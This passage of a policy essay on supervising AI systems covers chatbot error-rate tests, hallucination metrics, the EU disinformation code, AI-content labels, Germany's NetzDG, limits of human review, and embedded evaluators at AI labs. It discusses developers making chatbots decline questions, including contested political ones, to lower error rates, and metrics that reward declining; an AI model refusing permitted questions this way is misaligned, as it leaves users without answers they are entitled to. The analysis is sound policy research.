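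A limit on errors can also restrict what people learn. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 test questions and gets 80 wrong. The developer then makes it decline the 200 it is least sure about, which include 50 of the errors. Its error rate falls from 8% to under 4% (30 of 800), but it no longer answers 150 questions that it used to get right. Developers under pressure would probably make their chatbots decline questions on contested political subjects first, even if no official told them to. An authority should therefore require developers to report refusal rates alongside error rates, broken down by subject.

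Correction is the easiest part of the reply to defend, because records can show whether a court convicted Holmen of murder, and a judge can hear both sides before ordering anything. Even this power can be abused, since a person with a real conviction could demand its removal and a developer might find it cheaper to agree than to investigate. The person asking should have to supply evidence, and the developer should be able to contest the request.

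The Munich case shows why one correction may not be enough. After the publishers had sent Google a formal legal warning, a search on 10 February 2026 still produced much the same false answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. An effective order would name the false claim and require the developer to test for it with differently worded questions, then repeat the tests after each major update.

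## Has outside supervision reduced false outputs?

Nobody has shown that an authority made chatbots more accurate. Chatbots' answers have probably improved since 2024, but over the same period developers released better models, connected them to web search and faced bad publicity. No study separates the effects of these changes from the effect of supervision. The closest evidence that a law can change what people see online comes from a German act on hate speech.

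### How often are chatbots wrong?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest tests of chatbots' answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sources and context, and on whether the chatbot had mixed up fact and opinion or added a slant. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

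The share of false answers was lower than that. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, for instance when a link led to a page that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did worst overall, with problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sources, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%. Results also varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

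The BBC had run a similar test before, and the share of chatbot answers with a significant problem in its own results fell from 51% to 37%. Between the two rounds, developers updated their products and the BBC published its unflattering first results, in February 2025. The second round also seems to have used different versions of the chatbots. The comparison can't separate these explanations. The broadcasters are also not neutral judges, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

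The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still used the 2025 figures. It also cited a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from about 7% a year earlier.

Questions about how to vote are easier to mark, because election offices publish the right answers. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), researchers from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue first compiled correct answers from official sources. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 practical questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish. In English, 12% of the models' answers were outdated or inaccurate. Another 16% were correct but unclear or incomplete, for example because they left out a deadline. Meta's Muse Spark twice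 gave the date of Election Day as 4 November, a day late.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, and Muse Spark to 61%. Every model did worse in Spanish, where 18% of answers were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or past controversies, so the national error rate may be lower. They also asked each question only once, so the results don't show whether the answers would change if the questions were repeated.

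An earlier test reached five of its six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public versions have. Companies raised the same issue about a later test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that 14% of the chatbots' October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

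In early 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had judged about half of several models' answers to election questions inaccurate. One answer from Meta's Llama 2 was that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. A comparison of the results suggests a steep decline in errors.

| Test | Date | Subject | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
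|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News | Early 2024 | US elections | Most testers called it inaccurate | About 50% |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | News | Significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting in ten US states, in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Voting logistics | Wrong or outdated | 14% |

But the four tests used different questions, models and definitions of an error, so the table doesn't show a rate of improvement. The rise from 12% to 14% in 2026 is equally uninformative. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms, did find that accuracy was improving, though the answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

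Chatbots are better at rejecting political falsehoods than at explaining local procedures. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false claims about election fraud and similar subjects, no model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time in English. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. A well-known conspiracy theory has been refuted many times online, whereas a county's new rule on postal votes may appear on a single official page. An authority that tested only well-known falsehoods could therefore miss the errors most likely to make someone lose their vote.

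### Guessing when a model does not know

A model that does not know an answer can admit it or guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with hard factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models have to answer from memory, without search tools, as *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, explains. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

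wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore leaves out every question the model answered correctly. In the company's autumn 2026 results, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. Among Google's models, it was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and about 4% at medium effort, so the effort setting alone can make a large difference.

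The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its rate is 50% (10 of 20). Another model that answers 40 correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 45 has a lower rate, 25% (15 of 60), even though it gives more false answers.

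Something similar seems to happen at the top of the company's ranking, where Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description implies, Fable guessed wrongly on about 12% of the questions, more than half of the 21% it did not answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a hallucination rate of only 8%, so a limit on this rate alone could favour models that know little.

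Changes to a test can also look like changes in the models. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. To tell whether a developer has improved, an authority has to keep at least some of its questions fixed.

### Grok's false ballot deadlines

Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential election on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing a false claim from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, that the deadline for putting a candidate on the ballot had passed in nine states. All nine still allowed changes to the candidates. Only paying subscribers could use Grok, but screenshots of its answer reached millions of people, according to a letter published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024).

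The chief election officials of five states sent the letter to X's owner, Elon Musk, on 5 August. They asked X to direct users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the officials' national association. Later that month, X added a notice above Grok's election answers directing users to Vote.gov, another official site. The officials welcomed the change, according to ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn*.

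The letter probably did lead to the notice, which appeared soon afterwards and did almost exactly what the officials had asked, without a fine, a court order or the threat of either. But the letter did not cause X to correct the false answer, because X had already done so on 31 July, five days earlier. Earlier complaints or press coverage may have prompted that correction. It took ten days, long enough for the screenshots to spread to people who would never see the new answer.

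Nobody measured Grok's accuracy on a fixed set of election questions before and after the change. The notice directed users to a better source, but Grok could still give a wrong deadline directly below it. The notice also didn't address the fake images of candidates that people were making with Grok. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues found that a much newer version, Grok 4.3, gave accurate and complete answers to 66% of their English questions. That result can't be compared with 2024, and the developer interface they used may not have shown any notice. It does show that a good response to one complaint doesn't guarantee reliable answers two years later.

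### The EU's disinformation code

The EU has supervised false content on platforms for longer than it has supervised chatbots. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which commits them to measures such as labelling false posts, working with fact-checkers and giving researchers data. The code began in 2018 as a voluntary scheme. Since 1 July 2025 it has been part of the Digital Services Act framework, and regulators can use it as a benchmark for judging whether a platform complies with the Act.

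Botan and Meyer (2025), in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, assessed how the four companies carried out eight of the commitments in the first half of 2024. Two reviewers checked each service's own report and compared its claims with outside sources where they could. Of the 32 ratings, 4 were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft got a low rating on all eight commitments, although the researchers note that its services carry different risks from the other companies' services.

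A platform can report its work well without doing much about disinformation, so Botan and Meyer also surveyed 91 experts on whether the measures worked. The results of the two assessments sometimes differed. TikTok was rated highly for its reported data access, but the experts called its support for researchers poor. Meta's reported data access was only partial, but the experts rated its support for researchers excellent. The survey indicates how useful the measures were to people who work in the field, but it does not measure how many false posts users saw.

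Later accounts of the code have the same limitation. *The moment of truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, by the European fact-checking network EFCSN, found that platforms still did not fully comply after July 2025 and that some were officially abandoning their commitments. Fact-checkers have a stake in this, since one group of commitments concerns cooperation with them. The platforms published their first reports of 2026 under the new arrangement, but Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* points out that such reports do not prove compliance. Agence Europe's *European elections avoided pitfall of massive online disinformation* reports that changes platforms made around the 2024 European elections could not be directly linked to the European Commission's guidelines.

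### Measuring false posts on platforms

The organisation Science Feedback and its partners have measured how much false content users see. They searched six platforms for posts on health, migration, climate change, the war in Ukraine and national politics in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. For each platform and country, they drew 500 posts at random, giving widely viewed posts a greater chance of selection, and had professional fact-checkers assess them. Prevalence is the share of false or misleading posts among all those rated false or misleading, credible, or unverifiable. It applies only to posts on these subjects.

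The first round, Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), used data from spring 2025. The second, *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), used data from October 2025, so the code's new legal status began between the two measurements. Prevalence rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from 8.5% to 12% on YouTube. It stayed about the same on Facebook (15%), X (11%) and Instagram (8%), and LinkedIn again had the lowest rate, at 1%.

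These figures provide no evidence that the code's new status reduced false content, but they don't show that it failed. Three months is a short time for a platform to change its systems. Several companies had also cut back their fact-checking in early 2025, and prevalence might have risen further without the code. X could serve as a rough comparison because it left the code in 2023. Its rate did not rise, while the rates of two signatories did. However, the Digital Services Act also applies to X, and one platform is too small a sample to show what would have happened without the code.

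Researchers could make a better comparison with more data. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of public posts, as the Digital Services Act allows, but only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave the researchers access to tools for collecting posts. For the other three, the researchers had to rely on search functions and outside software.

### Do labels on AI-generated content change belief or sharing?

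The second round also looked for AI-generated content, which made up 24% of the false posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Some showed invented doctors giving health advice. Only 16.5% of the AI-generated falsehoods across all platforms had a visible label. The researchers collected these posts before the AI Act's labelling duties began in August 2026, so the figure is a baseline for measuring the effect of those duties.

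Experiments suggest that labels would have a small or poorly targeted effect on readers even if platforms labelled everything. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline "false".

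The label worked as a general warning against AI-generated headlines, which helps only if most of them are false. If a platform labels 100 false posts and 900 true ones, and each label stops one reader in twenty from believing the post, the labels protect some readers from 100 false posts but lead others to doubt 900 true ones. A fact-checker's label avoids this problem because it depends on the content, but someone has to check each claim first.

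In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some people that an AI had written the arguments, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the arguments were, or whether they meant to share them.

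The two results are compatible because readers have little besides the source to judge a headline by, but they may accept the reasons in an argument from anyone. Both experiments asked people what they would share instead of observing what they shared, and people scrolling through a real feed may not notice a label. The findings give authorities little reason to expect that labeling AI content will reduce belief in falsehoods.

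### Germany's law on hate speech

The best causal evidence on laws that make platforms remove content comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). From January 2018, large social networks faced fines of up to €50 million if they did not promptly remove illegal hateful posts. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) studied the law's effects on Twitter, now X, and in the places where Twitter users lived.

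The researchers collected all tweets containing the word "refugee" and scored them with Google software that estimates how many people would find a text offensive. Because a fading political crisis could also have made tweets less offensive after the law, they compared users whom the law was likely to affect strongly with users it was likely to affect less. The offensiveness of tweets by the most offensive quarter of users fell by 19% relative to the others. Among followers of the far-right party AfD, it fell by about 5%.

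The 19% figure may be too high, because people chosen for their unusually offensive earlier tweets will tend to look more moderate later even if nothing else changes. The AfD followers in the other comparison weren't chosen this way, so the 5% figure is probably more reliable. The data also included only tweets that were still online, so the fall combines tweets that Twitter deleted with tweets that people decided not to write.

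The law also seems to have reduced violence. After it took effect, attacks on refugees and similar incidents fell more in towns with more AfD followers on Facebook, by about 1% more for each standard deviation in followers per head. Before the law, trends in these incidents had been similar in towns with many followers and towns with few. The effect was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators, which suggests that the law made attacks harder to organise online. Surveys found no improvement in attitudes towards refugees. In a separate comparison with other countries, the researchers estimated that Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than it would have had without the law.

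This is much stronger evidence than anything on the disinformation code, because it includes measurements from before the law and compares groups that the law affected to different degrees. It shows that the threat of large fines can change what platforms carry. But the study covers hate rather than falsehood, and while a moderator can often recognise a threat or an insult from the post itself, a false voting deadline looks just like a true one. Deletion is also a poor remedy for chatbots, because they write a new answer each time someone asks. Nor do the German results show whether fines would make developers test more carefully or just block whole subjects.

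### Better models, competition and publicity

Developers replace their models so often that almost any comparison over time is between different products. If a chatbot makes fewer mistakes this year than last, its developer may have responded to an authority, or may have trained a better model because customers wanted one. For example, the false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen stopped appearing after OpenAI connected ChatGPT to web search, and no authority had ordered the change.

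Differences between models at the same moment are more informative. In June 2026 the share of accurate and complete English answers about voting ranged from 61% to 89% across six models. All six were answering American voters' questions under the same American laws, so the laws alone can't explain the gap. It probably reflects how developers trained their models and connected them to current sources. If so, the weaker models could improve with existing methods.

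Some authorities have also helped by supplying correct information. In 2024 OpenAI worked with the association of election officials that runs CanIVote.org. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now draws on voting data from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials. De la Fuente and colleagues advise officials to keep their websites up to date and open to the software that chatbots use to search. Supplying correct information may improve accuracy more than a fine would, but OpenAI chose to use the data and could stop. No published study has compared ChatGPT's voting answers with and without the new data.

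An authority could test whether its orders work by asking the supervised developer's system and its rivals' systems the same questions before and after it acts. The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose an order cuts one chatbot's error rate from 14% to 7% while a rival's stays at 14%. If each chatbot answered a separate set of 150 questions in each round, the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The authority would need about 350 questions in each set to reach two standard errors, though repeating the same questions would reduce that number.

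Researchers could also test the effect of a court order that applies in only one country. If Google corrected its search summaries about the two Munich publishers only for users in Germany, researchers could run the same searches from Austria, where the language and the underlying model would be the same. Any lasting difference between the two countries would be much easier to attribute to the court than a general improvement in the product would be.

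## What limits the supervising authorities?

To run tests like these, an authority needs people who can design them, access to the system, and the freedom to publish unwelcome results. Many authorities are short of staff, some rely on auditors paid by the developer, and in the United States a change of government has altered what officials count as bias. Requiring a human reviewer is much easier for an authority, because the organisation that uses the system supplies the reviewer. That may be one reason so many laws require human review, although Green argues that such requirements can do more harm than good.

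### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Of the 41 laws and guidance documents in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that people remain free to depart from the software's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green finds weaknesses in all of these approaches. Restrictions on fully automated decisions don't cover most of the government systems that have caused public anger, because a person usually makes the final decision in courts and welfare agencies. Letting people depart from the advice helps only if they reject wrong outputs, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that they often reject correct ones. Meaningful involvement normally requires the reviewer to understand the system. But in studies that Green cites, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and people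 who could see how a model worked became worse at noticing its mistakes.

Another limit is that an agency usually buys a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge when it is wrong. Green considers this judgement harder than making the prediction oneself. The argument is weaker where staff have information the system lacks, as the Allegheny hotline workers did.

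Green also objects that a human reviewer makes a doubtful system easier to defend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. If the score may not change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

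The reviewer can also take the blame for a system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face-recognition match, the three companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, only four in 100 matches would be right. An officer who accepted those four and rejected 90% of the wrong matches would still accept about ten wrong ones, so most of the accepted matches would be wrong. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use and supply the system.

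These cases are good evidence that a reviewer can serve as an excuse, but they do not show how often this happens or whether the agencies would have given up the software if nobody had promised a reviewer. Green also concedes that better design could help. For example, people in some experiments made better decisions when they were asked to record their own view before seeing the output.

### Justifying a system before using it

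Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must publish a written justification and have it approved by the public or an elected body before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. Green does not want agencies to remove reviewers and let the software decide.

The justification has to begin with whether to use an algorithm at all. Green would rule out some uses, such as face recognition by the police, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the answer depends on how reliable the algorithm has proved in testing and how much individual judgement the decision needs.

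| | Decision follows fixed rules | Decision needs individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm has proved reliable | The algorithm decides, alone or for the most part | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Algorithm has not proved reliable | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Before launch, Green suggests testing it first on lay people, which is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who would use it. After launch, the agency would record overrides and check them for racial differences. Under such a rule, the Dutch benefits office would have had to show in advance that officials could recognise a wrongly flagged family, which would have been difficult because they could not see why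 the model had flagged anyone.

Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example for the approval stage. Since 2018, city departments there have needed the city council's permission to use surveillance technology, and the council discusses the departments' reports at a public meeting. Federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, as they already do for new regulations.

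From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights before using them, and to send the results to the market surveillance authority. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. But deployers will only have to describe their human oversight, not prove that it works, and nobody will have to approve the systems.

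### Cost, delay and expertise

Green does not estimate what institutional oversight would cost, and a small town could not pay for a research programme each time it bought software. A basic trial need not be expensive, though. An agency might want to know, to within five percentage points, what share of errors its reviewers catch. If the true share is about 60%, it needs to test them on roughly 370 wrong outputs. If one in four practice files contains a wrong output, the trial needs about 1,480 files. At five minutes per file, 20 reviewers could finish in a little over six hours. They might be more alert than on an ordinary working day, so the result would probably overstate their usual performance, but the trial would still expose oversight that fails even under good conditions. Agencies that buy the same product could also share the work.

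Delay is a more serious objection, because the existing process may be worse than the new one. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 80 of every 1,000 claims and a new tool would cut that to 50. If an agency handles 1,000 claims a month, a year's delay would mean 360 avoidable wrong refusals. Nobody knows these figures before a test, but an agency could try the tool on a randomly chosen part of its claims. This would help some people sooner and produce the evidence needed to justify the tool. Requiring a new vote for every software update would add further delay, so the council could instead set conditions at the start, such as repeating the trial after any major change.

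The objection about expertise is the hardest to answer. If an agency can't tell whether a seller's figures are sound, city councillors probably can't either. A national body could check the technical evidence once on behalf of every council and leave councillors to decide whether their city wants the system. But a majority may approve software whose mistakes harm a minority, so a public vote cannot replace discrimination law.

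### Doubts among financial regulators

Financial regulators have come to doubt reviewers for a different reason. They think software may soon make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to check. Having a person approve each decision is usually called keeping a "human in the loop". In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought it more important to keep overall accountability than to have a human in the loop.

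The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together central banks and regulators from the world's main economies. In June it published draft guidance that lists "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among common misconceptions about AI. It is particularly concerned about agents, AI systems that can take hundreds of steps towards a goal by themselves and make a mistake at any step. The FSB considers real-time human monitoring impractical as firms use more agents, and suggests that firms may need other AI systems to help.

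In one of the FSB's case studies, people review the rules instead of individual decisions. A large bank uses an agent to look for new patterns of fraud and propose rules for detecting them, and its analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year. The FSB gives no comparison with similar banks, so other factors may explain part of the fall. The fall in losses also does not show how many honest customers the new rules inconvenienced, or whether they affected some groups more than others.

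Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do, and that regulators may need more sophisticated rules on accountability. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a possible shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

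One alternative is a "kill switch" that stops a system when it goes wrong. But industry and academic advisers warned in February that this could also block payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

The regulators are mostly talking about the near future. Breeden noted that trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, and that people still complete most purchases an agent recommends. A bank that refuses 200 loans a day can have someone read the files. Where a firm cannot review each case, holding its managers accountable gives them a reason to prevent mistakes, but it does not correct the refusal of a particular loan. The FSB therefore also suggests letting customers appeal. This relies on the customer noticing the problem, and the authority still has to find out whether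 the managers did their job.

### Staff and technical access

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will supervise most AI systems. Many had not set theirs up a year later, which was one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. The postponement gives these countries more time, but an authority that waits until late 2027 to hire specialists will have little time to learn the work before the first cases arrive.

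The AI Act requires national authorities to have enough money and staff, including people who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights. It does not set a minimum number of staff. Countries must report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate, so in effect each government is the first to judge whether it has provided enough.

The AI Office is larger than most national authorities will probably be. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technology specialists. Not all of them supervise companies. The Office reported on its innovation work and a plan for cybersecurity, as well as on enforcement, at a meeting in November 2026, according to Uuk.

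By a rough calculation, the Office could quickly run out of time. It sent its first information requests to more than 30 developers. If two specialists needed three weeks to study each reply, 30 replies would take 180 weeks of specialist time. Ten specialists would need more than four months to study them all, before testing any models.

The Office can legally demand a model's source code and weights, but it needs engineers who can use them and computers powerful enough to run the model. The open letter Uuk describes also calls for the EU to be able to check what developers report about their use of computing power. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, which would help with the shortage of expertise. But many of the people who know these models best have worked, or hope to work, for the companies that build them.

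### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Several outside checks depend on funding from the company being examined. Developers pay the notified bodies that assess some high-risk systems, and very large platforms pay for their yearly audits under the Digital Services Act. Meta both proposed and paid its outside reviewer, Guidehouse.

An audit can be useful even when the audited company pays for it. Guidehouse reported faults in Meta's calculations, and an auditor that approves a biased product risks its reputation. But an auditor that gives a client a failing result may lose the next contract, and the rejected applicants who would benefit from a strict audit are not its customers.

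Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. The European Central Bank charges banks an annual fee for supervision, but the banks can't switch to a more lenient supervisor. An AI authority could similarly assign an auditor to each developer and make the developer pay. This would require enough qualified auditors, and few firms yet have the expertise to examine the most advanced models.

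### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work more closely with them. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

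METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

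Readers of the assessment know that much evidence was removed, but they can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This is more serious because, according to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In May, METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports. METR expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that the updated review anticipated, and promised a further review if any other changes materially affected its opinions.

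Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still can't do the job of a regulator because it has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties that close would normally have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The two have similar access, but bank supervisors have more power because a bank can't ask them to leave.

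OpenAI described its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redaction would be as much of a problem in an assessment of bias. An evaluator might find that a model scores women's CVs lower because of something in its training data, which the developer might regard as a trade secret. The public would then read whether the model was biased but not why. One solution is to send the full report to a supervisory authority in confidence and publish a redacted version. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in the Dun & Bradstreet case, where an authority or a court sees trade secrets that may be withheld from the customer.

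### When governments disagree about bias

An authority that is independent of AI companies may still have to follow its government. In March 2024, under President Biden, the White House budget office told federal agencies to check whether AI that affected people's rights produced discriminatory results, and to reduce any discrimination they found. President Trump's administration replaced that guidance in April 2025 and took policy in the opposite direction through three executive orders that year.

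The order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, made disparate-impact cases a low priority and required agencies to review pending ones. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of 23 July, limits federal agencies to language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of an ideology that distorts answers. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

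The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, of 11 December, created a team at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws it considers burdensome. It singled out Colorado's law on AI discrimination, arguing that the law might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. An executive order can't override a state law; that takes a court or Congress. But a state authority with a small budget may hesitate to enforce a law that the federal government has promised to challenge.

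A developer can be accused of bias under either view. A hiring tool that deducts points for career breaks, for example, will tend to select fewer women. An official who cares about results would call the deduction biased unless breaks predict worse performance. If the developer removes it to select more women, an official who objects to any decision made with group results in mind could call the removal biased.

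Those who want to measure results argue that intent is hard to prove, and that a model trained on past decisions can repeat old discrimination, so a qualified woman can lose a job without anyone intending to discriminate. Their opponents argue that the law should protect individuals rather than balance groups, and that gaps can have many causes besides discrimination. Like the Justice Department, they fear that employers will favour some groups to avoid lawsuits. They also point out that corrections can go wrong. The July order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy.

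The administration argues that companies, especially small ones, can't reasonably follow 50 sets of state rules. The states reply that Congress has not passed a general AI law, so blocking state laws would leave people with little protection. The purchasing order is easier to defend in principle, since a government may decide what it buys. But a developer may prefer to train one model for everybody, in which case the government's terms would also shape the answers that private users get.

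The EU has a different political problem because its AI Office belongs to the Commission, which is also seeking a global agreement on AI. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels hopes the Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections will make American support more likely. The Commission may therefore have to decide whether to fine an American developer while negotiating with that developer's government. There is no public evidence that this conflict has held back a case, but a separate agency would not face it.

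Some findings of bias should survive a change of government. If a model gives a CV a lower score only because the name on it is a woman's, both American camps would call that discrimination, and so would a European court. An authority that wants its work to last could start with tests for this kind of bias. It could publish the selection rates for each group of real applicants alongside the results, so that the size of any gap is on record even if a later government disputes what it means.
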